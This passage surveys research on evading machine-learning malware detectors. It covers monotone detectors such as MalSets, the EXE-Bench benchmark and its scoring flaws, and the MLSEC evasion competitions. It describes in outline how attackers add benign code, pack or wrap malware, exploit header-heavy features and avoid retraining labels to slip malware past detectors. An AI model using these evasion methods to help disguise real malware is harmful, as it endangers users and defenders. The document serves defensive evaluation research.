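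### MalSets and the cost of monotonicity

A monotone detector's robustness doesn't depend on which attacks its developers anticipated, as long as the attacker only adds content. How much accuracy it loses is an open question. Herzog and colleagues measured the loss for MalSets, their detector that keeps only the strongest responses to an app's text strings and combines them with non-negative weights.

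Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps uploaded to Google Play from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They counted an app as malicious if at least two products on VirusTotal flagged it. They trained every detector on the apps from 2021, used the first half of 2022 to choose settings, and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month they also updated each detector with the correct labels of 400 new apps, usually those it was least certain about. This imitates a company with a few analysts who can check only a small share of new apps.

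The attacks used a collection of 33,280 pieces of code from benign apps and added up to 100 of them to each malicious app. The five attackers differ in how they choose the pieces. The table gives the average evasion rate against all the non-monotone detectors.

| Attacker | How it chooses code | Average evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random, without knowing the features | 62.3% |
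| Informed random | At random among pieces that add a feature the detector uses | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | Guided search using the detector's answers | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping a piece only if the score drops | 89.5% |
| APG | The piece that lowers the score most, calculated from the weights | 96.4% |

The attack worked on most files even when the attacker chose code blindly. In the Windows experiment by Dautartas and colleagues, adding random imports had almost no effect. Blind choice probably worked better here because each piece of code comes from a benign app and brings related features with it, and because the attacker may add so many pieces.

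The comparison covered twelve existing detectors. APG, the white-box attack, got at least 95.7% of previously detected malware past every non-monotone detector except RAMDA, the neural network for which the 379-feature input was designed. The table shows seven of the twelve, plus MalSets and an unconstrained version of MalSets that allows negative weights in the last stage. APG got every file past the five detectors not shown, whose F1 scores without an attack ranged from 24.2 to 38.1.

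| Detector | F1 without attack | Evasion rate of APG | F1 under APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets, unconstrained | 48.1 | 96.5% | 2.3 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100% | 0.0 |
| TIF | 39.6 | 100% | 0.0 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 100% | 0.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% | 0.0 |
| RAMDA | 36.3 | 64.4% | 15.2 |
| MalCertain | 29.9 | 95.7% | 5.0 |
| MonoGBT (monotone trees) | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |

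RAMDA's developers designed it to resist added content, and the blind attacker achieved an evasion rate of only 12.2% against it, compared with 36.5% for EvadeDroid and 64.4% for APG. Sec-SVM, a linear detector that limits the size of its weights, also to resist added content, is one of the five detectors that APG evaded completely.

Herzog and colleagues adapted APG to MalSets so that it could rank every piece of code exactly. If S is the malicious app and o the added code, the score changes by

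Σ wⱼ · max(0, rⱼ(o) − rⱼ(S))

where rⱼ is the strongest response in position j and wⱼ is its weight. No weight is negative, so even the best piece of code can't lower the score. The 0% in the table follows from the design and mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly.

The monotonicity constraint lowers MalSets' F1 by 9.7 points, about a fifth of the unconstrained version's score. Other detectors lost a larger share of their F1 when made monotone, with drops of 22.8% for the linear Drebin detector, 37.2% for boosted trees and 64.9% for DeepDrebin. Herzog and colleagues also tried restricting only DeepDrebin's output layer. This lowered F1 by 20 points and gave no protection, because added features could still cancel malicious evidence in the earlier layers.

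The comparison with existing detectors slightly favours MalSets, which reads every string in an app, while the others were limited to a vocabulary of 10,000. With 100,000 strings, the F1 of the monotone trees rose from 23.9 to 28.2. A monotone model that also keeps maxima, but replaces the text encoder with a list of which strings are present, reached 40.5 with the larger vocabulary, slightly more than MalSets. A monotone detector therefore doesn't need the encoder to be accurate here, although the encoder did make the model's confidence a better guide to whether its verdict was right. Keeping maxima matters more, since a model that does so scored 36.9 even with only 10,000 strings and no text encoder.

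An F1 of 38.4 is low in absolute terms. A detector would get this score if, for example, it caught 38.4% of malware and 38.4% of its alarms were real. Among 1,000 apps of which 95 are malicious, roughly the share in the test period, it would catch about 36 malicious apps and flag about 59 clean ones, a false positive rate of more than 6%. The labels may be part of the reason, since apps that only two or three products flag are often borderline. All the detectors were scored against the same labels, so their ranking is more informative than their scores.

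Herzog and colleagues tested only attacks that add features, so the 0% evasion rate doesn't apply to attackers who remove or disguise them. They also calculated in advance how each piece of code would affect the features, instead of building every altered app. This doesn't change the result for MalSets, but the high evasion rates for the other detectors depend on the assumption that an app still works with up to 100 pieces of foreign code added.

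### Attacks that avoid retraining

Companies retrain their detectors when they see signs of concept drift. One common sign is uncertainty, since a model's predictions tend to be less certain for files unlike those it was trained on. If a detector uses uncertainty to choose which files analysts check, malware that it classifies as benign with high confidence evades both detection and review.

Herzog and colleagues tested this by using APG to alter every malicious app from January 2022 onwards and adding the altered apps to the monthly pool from which they chose files to label. In one version, the attacker stopped adding code once the detector classified the app as benign. In the other, the attacker continued until the detector's confidence was also high enough that the app would probably not be chosen for labelling.

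| Detector | F1 without attack | Evasion, attacker stops early | F1, attacker stops early | Evasion, attacker avoids labelling | F1, attacker avoids labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets, unconstrained | 48.1 | 24.5% | 36.7 | 24.5% | 30.3 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 26.0% | 32.3 | 20.7% | 34.1 |
| HCC | 38.1 | 82.9% | 7.2 | 90.9% | 2.8 |
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 | 100% | 0.0 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

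Retraining on altered malware helped some detectors a lot. The evasion rate fell from 96.5% to 24.5% against the unconstrained version of MalSets, and from 100% to 26.0% against DRMD, which uses reinforcement learning. The linear Drebin detector didn't recover at all. HCC, a neural network designed for monthly updates, recovered only a little, and it did worse when the attacker avoided labelling.

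Avoiding labelling did not always help the attacker, and it made DRMD slightly harder to evade. Analysts check 400 apps each month regardless of the detector's overall confidence, so some altered malware probably still reached them. The evasion rate can also understate the damage. For the unconstrained MalSets it stayed at 24.5%, but F1 fell from 36.7 to 30.3. The evasion rate counts only malware that the detector recognised before alteration, so the drop in F1 must come from other missed malware or extra false alarms.

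These results weaken the case for accepting the drawbacks of monotonicity. If attackers stop early and analysts label 400 apps a month, the unconstrained model does nearly as well as MalSets even when every malicious app has been altered to evade detection, and much better when none has. MalSets has a clear advantage if attackers also avoid labelling, or if altered malware never reaches the analysts. During retraining, however, an attacker could add malicious features to benign apps and so train MalSets to treat harmless content as suspicious. Herzog and colleagues leave this other weakness to future work.

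### Certificates against realistic changes

Certification removes the need to ask whether a test attack was strong enough, but only for edits up to a fixed size. RS-Del's 91% certified accuracy applies to edits of up to 128 bytes. DRSM, a 2024 detector that uses smoothing without random noise, also certifies only a bounded number of changed bytes. The weakest attack in the recent Windows tests by Ponte and colleagues appends about 500 bytes, roughly four times RS-Del's 128 bytes. Their GAMMA attacks insert content from 10 or 50 sections of clean programs. Finding out how many of the resulting files RS-Del detects would require an experiment.

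ERDALT, the feature-learning method by Gimenez and colleagues, sets no fixed limit on the size of an edit but covers only edits known during training. An adaptive attacker would look for an edit that training left out, so a test that uses only known edits would be weak evidence of the method's robustness.

### Detectors with several stages

A defence can also combine several kinds of detection. PEberus, which won a public evasion competition, is one example. Another is a detector that Ponte and colleagues built from signatures, a tree model and an emulator. Its emulator can catch an altered file only if the earlier stages pass it on.

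In the faster versions, a value δ determines which files reach the emulator. If p is the probability of malware according to the tree model, the system

- clears the file if p ≤ δ,
- flags it if p ≥ 1 − δ,
- sends it to the emulator otherwise.

Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. To bypass the emulator, an attacker must push the estimated probability of malware down to 0.01% at the lowest value, but only to 3.7% at the highest. A larger δ sends fewer files to the emulator, which saves computing time but also makes the attacker's task easier.

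Filtering can also save time during training. In two of the faster versions, the tree model trains only on the 79,319 of 100,212 programs that the signatures and the list of known clean files leave unclassified. Accuracy on ordinary files drops only slightly, but Ponte and colleagues find that training on less data makes the system less robust, which a test on unaltered malware would not show.

Their strongest attacker knew the signatures and had an exact copy of the tree model but did not know δ, so this attacker picked a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 1% on other data. An altered file could therefore pass the attacker's copy and still score in the range that the real system sends to the emulator. An attacker who learned δ could alter files to score below it, so the measured robustness of the faster versions may be too high.

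The choice of test files creates further uncertainty. The malware dates from April 2022, while nearly half of the clean programs come from a collection made in 2024, which breaks the rule that both kinds should come from the same period. Ponte and colleagues also left out programs that the system couldn't process. Such failures are common, since the emulator produced usable reports for only 78,084 of the 100,212 training programs. If a company lets files through when the emulator fails, an attacker can try to cause that failure, and if it blocks them, false alarms rise.

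## Ranking detectors on equal terms with EXE-Bench

A detector's published results depend on the test files, false positive rate and attacks its developers chose. *Bytes to Threats* reports that its transformer caught 98.6% of the malware in a test set of 30,233 files and wrongly flagged 1.94% of the clean files. The tree model by Vieira and colleagues caught 97.5% of the malware in different files and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. These figures don't show which detector is better, because the transformer caught slightly more malware but had about twice the false positive rate. The choice of test files can also change a detector's results by more than this small gap, as the tree model's poor result on SOREL-20M showed.

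A comparison within one paper can be unequal too. The transformer in *Bytes to Threats* beat MalConv, but every model in that test read only 50,000 bytes of each file, a fortieth of MalConv's usual input.

Attack results are even harder to compare. Ponte and colleagues found that earlier comparisons used between 104 and many thousands of files, set detection thresholds in different ways, and mixed ready-made models with newly trained ones. Many tested only one attack strength, and few measured ageing or how long a file took to scan. Commercial test laboratories rank antivirus products on common files, but Ponte and colleagues point out in their work on the three-layer detector that those rankings cover detection and false alarms and leave out robustness and computing needs. EXE-Bench, released in July 2026, measures all of these for 30 static detectors under the same conditions.

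### Thirty models and one training set

Every model in EXE-Bench trains on files from the 2017 edition of EMBER. Ponte and colleagues downloaded the original files from VirusTotal and obtained 749,986 programs, of which 399,992 were malicious and 349,994 clean. They split these at random, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The random split makes the test easier than EMBER's original one, which used only files from after the training period.

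The 30 models come from only six basic designs:

- The EMBER tree model uses features that experts chose by hand.
- MalConv reads up to 2,000,000 raw bytes of a file.
- NGramConv and AvastStyleConv each read up to 512,000 bytes.
- BBDnn, a deeper network, reads only the first 102,400 bytes.
- ResNet18, a network for image recognition, treats each program as a grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

The other 24 models are certified variants of MalConv, NGramConv, AvastStyleConv and BBDnn. Each network appears with two defences that use random noise and four that vote on pieces of the file. The benchmark compares these six ways of adding a certificate, but includes only one model with hand-built features.

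To measure how the models aged, Ponte and colleagues ran them, without retraining, on files from Speakeasy, a dataset collected in 2022. They grouped the files by compile timestamp into ten four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022, discarding files with implausible dates. The ten periods contain 43,504 files, about a third of the dataset.

Ponte and colleagues used 5,000 unpacked programs from the EMBER test set for the attack tests. One attack rewrites a header that Windows keeps for compatibility with old systems, another inserts a small block of content, and several versions of GAMMA add data copied from clean programs. The attacker sees the model's score but not its weights and may submit at most 500 versions of a program, in rounds of ten. They also tested each altered file against all the other models to see whether the attack transferred.

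### Four metrics and one score

EXE-Bench gives each model four marks between 0 and 1.

**Performance (P)** is the F1 score on the test set. Models that output a probability use a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate. The certified models classify by majority vote instead, so their false positive rates can differ.

**Ageing (T)** is the average F1 over the ten later periods, weighted by the number of files in each:

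T = Σ (files in period i / all files) × F1ᵢ

The weights stop a tiny sample from distorting the result. If a model has an F1 of 0 on two files and 0.8 on 100 others, the plain average is 0.4 and the weighted average is 0.78.

**Robustness (R)** starts from DR(ε), the share of altered files that the model still detects when the attacker may change up to ε bytes. Insertions and replacements both count towards ε. R is the area under this curve, divided by the largest change in the benchmark so that a perfect score is 1:

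R = (1 / ε_max) × ∫ DR(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

**Speed (I)** is e^(−t), where t is the average number of seconds the model takes per file on an ordinary processor. A model that takes 0.1 seconds scores 0.90, one that takes 1 second scores 0.37, and one that takes 3 seconds scores 0.05.

The overall score S is the plain average of the four. The EMBER tree model won with

S = (0.99 + 0.78 + 0.80 + 0.87) / 4 = 0.86

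It ranked first in performance, ageing and robustness. It lost marks on speed because extracting the features takes time, although a speed mark of 0.87 means only about 0.14 seconds per file. After extraction, retraining the trees on 600,000 files takes four minutes, while retraining most of the networks takes hours.

### What accuracy alone hid

The table shows the six basic designs and two certified variants of BBDnn. BBDnnFDRS votes on chunks of a fixed size, and BBDnnRsDel deletes bytes at random.

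| Model | P | T | R | I | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnnFDRS | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnnRsDel | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

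Five of the six basic designs perform almost equally well on unaltered files from 2017. MalConv matches the tree-based models at 0.99 on this test, but its robustness score is 0.18 against their 0.80. ResNet18 scores 0.97 on the same test and 0.01 on robustness. Even the two weakest attacks, which change a few thousand bytes at most, defeated it. Ponte and colleagues explain that cutting a program into rows of pixels puts unrelated bytes next to each other, and that a block of added content disrupts the patterns the network relies on.

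Ageing also separates the models, but less clearly. The F1 scores of the best six rose and fell from one period to the next instead of declining steadily. F1 depends on the share of malware in a sample, which varied between periods, and some of the timestamps are probably false. The last period also holds 18,864 of the 43,504 files, so it makes up 43% of the average. A model with an F1 of 0.9 in the first nine periods and 0.6 in the last would get 0.77. A model with the reverse scores would get 0.73, even though it had improved. T therefore measures average performance on later files but is a poor measure of how fast a model ages.

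### Why certified variants of BBDnn did worse

Plain BBDnn has a robustness score of 0.79, and none of its six certified variants exceeds 0.62. These scores don't contradict the certificates, because GAMMA can add far more content than the certificates cover.

Ponte and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. A certified variant classifies small or incomplete views of a file and takes a majority vote. GAMMA adds content from clean programs, so many of those views contain mostly benign code or data and are classified as benign.

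The other reason is plain BBDnn's short input window. The network processes only the first 102,400 bytes, so a larger injection may not help the attacker further. Ponte and colleagues offer both explanations tentatively. They could test the second by retraining BBDnn with a longer window and repeating the attacks.

The other three networks show that certification doesn't always reduce robustness.

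| Network | R, plain version | R, best certified variant | R, worst certified variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Certified variants improved on NGramConv and AvastStyleConv, which the attacks had defeated almost completely, but none of these variants reached 0.20. Voting may help a very fragile network but harm one that already resists these attacks.

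The certified models had an easier test. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing time, so they were tested only on files made to fool the other six models. Direct attacks would probably have lowered their scores further, which makes their poor results compared with plain BBDnn more convincing.

However, Ponte and colleagues had to simplify the variants that use random noise by cutting each file to the network's input window, because the original versions did not fit in their graphics processor's memory. They also used 100 noisy copies per file and did not calculate certified accuracy, which would have required about 4,000 copies for the variants that delete bytes. The benchmark therefore measures how these models perform against particular attacks, but not what robustness can be guaranteed.

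BBDnn's short window may also inflate its score. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks may have favoured models with short windows. An attacker who knows about the window could concentrate on the part of the file that the network reads, or try to move malicious content out of that part. The score of 0.79 is good evidence that BBDnn resists large injections outside that window, but much weaker evidence that it recognises malware whatever an attacker adds.

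### What the robustness score rewards

R weights every byte of the budget equally, and the budget can be several megabytes. If the largest change is 5,000,000 bytes, changes of up to 4,096 bytes make up less than 0.1% of the scale. A detector that missed every file with a change that small but caught all the others would still score above 0.999.

The next table compares two imaginary detectors on this scale.

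| | Detection, up to 100,000 bytes changed | Detection, more than 100,000 bytes changed | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 50% | 0.51 |
| Detector B | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |

Detector B gets the higher score, but R averages over all sizes of change, as if the attacker picked one at random. An attacker who can choose the size will choose the one that works best, which evades detector B 60% of the time and detector A 50%.

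Large changes do matter for malware, but the averaging affects the top of the ranking. BBDnn detects more altered files than the EMBER trees only after the attacker has injected a few megabytes. That range takes up much of the scale, which helps BBDnn finish just 0.01 behind the trees. A logarithmic scale would probably show a clearer lead for the trees. Ponte and colleagues also removed GAMMA's usual penalty on added content, so the files it produces can be much larger than evasion required.

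R is calculated from altered files, most of which were made to fool a model other than the one being tested, so it also doesn't measure how well a detector resists direct attacks. If each of the six directly attacked models contributed the same number of files, a detector could miss every file made against it, catch all the rest, and still detect 83% of the total. The trees' score of 0.80 therefore doesn't conflict with the laboratory tests in which GAMMA evaded EMBER's trees with 50% or more of the files. Those tests also used different files and thresholds.

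The exemption for certified models creates a further problem. Take a detector that flags every file without looking at it. It would get full marks for robustness and practically full marks for speed. About 53% of the test files are malicious, so its F1 there would be 0.70. If half the later files were malicious, its ageing score would be 0.67, and its overall score would be

(0.70 + 0.67 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.84

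That score would rank third, just behind BBDnn. Malware makes up about 71% of Speakeasy as a whole, and with that mixture the useless detector would score 0.88 and rank first. Models with a calibrated threshold can't get this result because they are held to a 1% false positive rate, but the scoring doesn't prevent it for a model that votes. BBDnnRS, which hides random bytes, has the third-best robustness score, 0.62, but a performance score of only 0.67. Without its false positive rate, readers can't tell how much of that robustness comes from flagging too many files.

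### How much the ranking depends on speed

Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orders. The rankings from the four EXE-Bench metrics have a W of 0.48, which is moderate agreement, so the order of the models depends a good deal on how the metrics are combined.

Ponte and colleagues removed one metric at a time and recalculated the ranking. Without the speed metric, BBDnnRsDel rose from 22nd place to fourth. Its other scores are good, but it takes about three seconds per file, which reduces its speed score to 0.05. Removing the ageing metric moved no model by more than six places. The published leaderboard also gives each model's average rank across the four metrics, where BBDnnRsDel ties for eighth.

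A three-second delay may be far too slow for a laptop that checks every new program but acceptable for a mail server that scans a few attachments. Equal weights also let a detector's speed offset almost no robustness in the average. ResNet18 scores 0.61 overall even though the weakest attacks defeat it, while BBDnnRsDel scores 0.56 with a robustness of 0.61. A company could avoid this by setting a minimum for each metric before comparing averages.

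The winner depends on the weights. The trees lead BBDnn by less than 0.01, and BBDnn would overtake them if speed counted for slightly more than 30% of the total instead of 25%. Ponte and colleagues provide an online dashboard where users can change the weights. The trees have a larger lead over BBDnn in ageing, 0.78 against 0.67, which doesn't depend on any weights.

### Models and conditions that are missing

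EXE-Bench includes no adversarially trained models, for practical reasons. According to Ponte and colleagues, the fastest published method of adversarial training for raw-byte detectors took 5.7 days to make three passes through fewer than 300,000 files, half as many as in their own training set, and the attack code needed to reproduce that training was unavailable or incomplete. Because the benchmark omits one of the main defences, its ranking cannot show whether the EMBER trees are more robust than a network trained to resist attacks.

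EXE-Bench also lacks monotone models. Most of its attacks only add content, which a monotone model can resist by design if its features are suitable. Herzog and colleagues showed with MalSets that a monotone Android detector can keep much of its accuracy. A similar Windows model might rival the trees' robustness score, though it could lose more on performance.

Ponte and colleagues left out transformers because training them takes too much graphics memory and earlier work had found them much slower than MalConv without a clear gain in detection. The ranking also has no detectors that prompt a general language model. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) cites a test on code recovered from Windows programs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80.1% of the time and boosted trees 98.5%. On samples from 2025, Gemini's accuracy fell to 64.2%. Newer language models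 may do better, but that result gives little reason to think that including one would have changed the top of the ranking.

The benchmark also tests ageing and attacks separately. It attacks files from the training period and leaves later files unaltered, although a company's detector has to cope with new malware that is also disguised. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studies that combination in detectors updated monthly. Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) point out that a retrained detector may miss malware that the previous version caught, and propose an add-on, EXE-scanner, that balances this risk against robustness. EXE-Bench does not measure such missed detections because its models never change after initial training.

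### Lessons from attacks on image models

The robustness score follows an approach that Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) developed for images in *AttackBench*. AttackBench uses the area under the curve to rank attacks rather than models. It compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes through the model, counting both output and gradient calculations.

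For every image, AttackBench records the smallest change with which any of the attacks succeeded. Together these minima form an imaginary best attack. If ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ the change at which the best attack fools the model on every image, A the area under the curve for the attack being ranked, and A* the area for the best attack, the attack's score on that model is

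(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

With ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 10, ρε₀ is 9. If the best attack leaves an area of 3 and another leaves 4.5, the second attack scores (9 − 4.5) / (9 − 3) = 0.75. An attack that matches the best one on every image scores 1.

The formula includes ρ because the curve of a model with low accuracy starts lower. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the raw area can't be compared fairly across models whose initial accuracy differs. EXE-Bench compares raw areas without correcting for this difference. The effect is small for the EMBER trees and BBDnn, which score 0.99 and 0.97 on clean data, but larger for models such as AvastStyleConv, which scores 0.78.

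AttackBench also found that different implementations of the same attack can give very different results. In the same test on small images, one version of the APGD attack scored 90.9% and another only 26%. The weaker version restarted its search five times by default instead of once, so it used up its allowance before it could look for smaller changes. In tests on larger images, two versions differed by almost 60 percentage points because they used different loss functions. A researcher who used the weaker code would have greatly overestimated the robustness of the image classifiers.

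EXE-Bench faces the same risk because all its attacks use a genetic algorithm implemented in a single software library. A model that resists them may still fail against a gradient attack, or against the same attack with more queries. No attack in AttackBench matched the hypothetical best attack on every image, so Cinà and colleagues recommend combining several.

EXE-Bench already has the files to do something similar. Nine versions of the attacks against six models would give up to 54 altered copies of each program. A detector that catches 80% of the copies could still miss at least one copy of every program, and a real attacker needs only one to get through. Counting a program as detected only when the model catches all its copies would be a stricter measure of robustness and closer to the situation a defender faces.

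## Public evasion competitions

In a public competition, outsiders with a reason to succeed attack the detectors. In many laboratory studies, by contrast, the researchers who built a defence also chose how to attack it, and the attacks in EXE-Bench all came from one software library. In 2019, 2020 and 2021, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) gave contestants 50 malicious Windows files and asked them to alter each one until trained detectors classified it as clean. An altered file earned a point for every detector it evaded, if it still behaved like the original in a sandbox.

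| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People registered | About 70 | About 60 | More than 120 |
| Detectors to evade | 3 open models | 1 open model, 2 secret ones | 6 models from contestants |
| Attacker's access | Weights and code | Verdicts only | Verdicts only |
| Highest possible score | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Winning score | 150 | 150 | 196 |
| Winner's queries | No limit on local tests | 741 | 600 |

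### Three open models in 2019

The security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, ran the first contest with the testing company MRG Effitas and the sandbox maker VMRay. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes the three targets, all trained on EMBER2018: a decision-tree model, MalConv, and a version of MalConv with non-negative weights. The organisers set the thresholds low enough for every model to detect all 50 malware files. At those thresholds, the decision-tree model flagged fewer than 0.5% of clean files, but each MalConv model flagged more than half.

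MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that only 11 contestants evaded at least one model. William Fleshman, who had helped to develop the non-negative MalConv, was the first to reach 150 points, and another contestant did so a few hours later. Microsoft (2020) wrote in its announcement of the next contest that dozens of others had achieved high scores, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 11. The scoring system also accepted some broken files and rejected some working ones, and a few contestants wrongly believed for days that they had a perfect score. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* therefore gives its own entrant's 133 points as provisional.

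Contestants could lower the non-negative MalConv's score by adding content to a file, although its design should in theory have prevented this, because the supplied version had the output-stage fault that Gibert and colleagues later reported. Some contestants also packed the malware or hid it inside another program, and a monotone model gives no guarantee against disguised content. The low threshold should have made the attackers' task harder, since a file had to score below more than half of all clean files to pass.

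None of these approaches requires calculating gradients. Access to the models still helped, because contestants could test as many versions as they liked on their own computers.

### Hidden defences in 2020

Microsoft sponsored the second contest, and the security company CUJO AI took over much of the organising. Teams could now submit their own detectors. A detector had to flag at least 90% of malware and at most 1% of clean files in a hidden test set, and return a verdict within five seconds. Only two teams submitted valid detectors. The organisers added a tree model based on EMBER as a third target.

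Attackers then had six weeks to alter 50 new files, none larger than 2 MB. They could submit a file and see each model's verdict, but not its score. If two contestants tied on evasions, the one with fewer queries won. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that this rule made contestants more cautious and that they submitted files much more slowly than the year before. Five contestants evaded at least one model, and the three models checked files 5,654 times in all.

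At first, the organisers mistakenly announced Ryan Reeves as the winner, after he overtook the leaders in the last hours with fewer queries. The rules required winners to publish their methods. When an organiser read Reeves's account, he realised that for the last five days the system had accepted every altered file as working, even those that crashed. The organisers then gave first place to Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of SECRET, a research team at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil.

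CUJO AI also submitted ten of the original files to VirusTotal, where on average 79% of the products detected them. Detection fell to 62% for the winners' versions of the same files, and to 53% for versions with a simple alteration that did not target machine-learning models. Ten files are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison suggests that the winning files were not especially effective at evading commercial products.

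### PEberus and its attackers

The winning defence, PEberus, came from a team at the Technical University of Braunschweig. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe a detector with ten components, any one of which can flag a file:

- Three simple checks look for signs of added content, such as data in gaps that are normally empty, an unusually large block at the end of the file, or duplicate sections.
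- Four decision-tree models use different selections of EMBER's features, without the header fields that attackers can easily change.
- A monotone tree model counts short byte patterns. Quiring and colleagues trained it on only 22,000 files and expected it to detect less malware than an ordinary model, so they used it as an extra layer.
- A set of signatures recognises well-known malware families.
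- A memory of previously flagged files catches new ones that closely resemble them, since an attacker who keeps adjusting a file submits many similar versions.

An attacker must evade all ten components at once, but their false alarms add up. If each component wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of clean files, together they would reach the 1% limit. Because of this limit, Quiring and colleagues decided against having the memory store every submitted file. Storing every file could have revealed repeated probing even when the detector passed the files, but the organisers might submit the same clean files more than once, and PEberus could then have flagged them.

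| Defence | Evasions | Relative evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| PEberus | 65 | 23% |
| SECRET's detector | 165 | 58% |
| EMBER baseline | 270 | 94% |

The relative evasion rate counts only files that still worked and had evaded at least one of the three defences. The figures imply about 286 such files. Every file that fooled only the weak baseline therefore lowered PEberus's rate. Another 100 of them would have reduced it from 23% to 17% without any improvement in the defence.

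The rate also depends heavily on one team. SECRET got altered versions of all 50 malicious files past PEberus, so the other attackers together account for at most 15 of the 65 evasions. SECRET hid the malware in encoded form inside another program. PEberus used only static analysis, so it could not recover the hidden content. The five-second limit had discouraged its developers from adding dynamic analysis. An attacker who relied on digital signatures succeeded with only 18% of files. Another added content from clean programs, as GAMMA does, and got nothing past PEberus.

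Quiring and colleagues concluded that most contestants had relied on their knowledge of malware and static analysis instead of systematically attacking a learned model. The contestants also did much of their testing on their own models before querying the real targets, which helps explain why SECRET needed only 741 queries. A defense that remembers earlier submissions offers little protection against an attacker who has already done most of the testing on other models.

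### SECRET as attacker and defender

SECRET (2020), the winning team's account of the contests, attributes much of the team's success to preparation. The team had finished second in 2019 and already had a sandbox for checking whether altered files worked, along with local copies of that year's models. In 2020 it began with files that evaded the old EMBER model, and enough of them also evaded the new baseline to give it a good start. It then attacked its own detector, whose features it knew. It left PEberus, the only one of the three targets that was truly unknown to it, until last.

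SECRET also reports a weakness in its own method. Files disguised in the same way resembled one another, so a defender could look for the resemblance instead of the malware inside. PEberus's memory uses this idea, but SECRET still got past it.

SECRET's defence was a random forest trained on 1.6 million EMBER files, using features that the team considered harder to manipulate. The detector passed a file only if the forest gave it at least an 80% probability of being clean. SECRET reports that this lowered the false positive rate from 8.5% to less than 0.1%. This can't be the false positive rate in the usual sense, because a stricter condition for passing files can't reduce the number of clean files flagged. The team measured the 8.5% on malware from the previous contest, so the figure probably refers to missed malware.

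Before the 2020 contest, SECRET's detector caught 88.9% of 594 altered files from 2019. During the contest, attackers evaded it 165 times. The two results use different measures, but a defender who saw only the first could easily have been overconfident, because the 2019 files were attacks on other models, while the 2020 contestants could keep adjusting their files until SECRET's detector passed them.

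### Six defences in 2021

In 2021, the attackers faced six detectors, all from contestants. SECRET won both the attack and defence challenges, and Alejandro Mosquera came second in both. Mosquera's *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* (2021) describes a defence with several layers. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), the top contestants got between 25 and 32 of the 50 files past all six detectors. The winners needed about three queries per evasion, compared with about five in 2020, though the organisers may not have counted queries the same way in both years.

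CUJO AI also reports that attackers evaded the best models less than 0.2% of the time in almost 90,000 submissions. This 2021 rate isn't directly comparable with PEberus's 23% in 2020, because it includes every failed attempt, while the 2020 rate leaves out files that evaded nothing. It is unclear from the published results whether each model received all 90,000 submissions or the total covers all six models together. If each model received them all, a rate just under 0.2% would allow almost 180 evasions per model, more than the 65 against PEberus. If the total covers all six, it would allow about 30 per model.

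A team from the antivirus company Kaspersky gives a more detailed account in *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won* (2021). The team first tried a standard research method, training a neural network on EMBER and using its gradients to choose what to add to the malware. The altered files also fooled other models the team had trained on the same data, but five of the six contest detectors still caught them, and the sixth was so weak that almost any change fooled it. Success against several models trained on one dataset was a poor predictor of success against detectors built by other people.

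Kaspersky's team did better after studying which features the detectors relied on. Three of the six detectors gave so much weight to headers and other metadata that they could label a file benign even when its main contents were malicious. The team's new versions earned about 180 points before the behaviour check, enough for second place. But many of them no longer worked properly in the official sandbox, and the team finished sixth. It had tested them on its own system, partly because of technical problems with the official one. Counting evasions without running the files would have ranked Kaspersky's attack among the best in the contest.

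### How the rules shaped attacks and defences

The contestants were more independent than attackers in a laboratory study, but not completely independent. The organisers had published advice on evading detectors, and CUJO AI notes that in 2020 both SECRET and the runner-up used methods it had recommended. CUJO AI also encouraged attackers to enter a defence so that they would know one of the targets. At least 50 of the 165 evasions that counted against SECRET's detector in 2020 came from SECRET's own attack. A team trying to win both challenges has to choose between earning attack points and protecting its defence.

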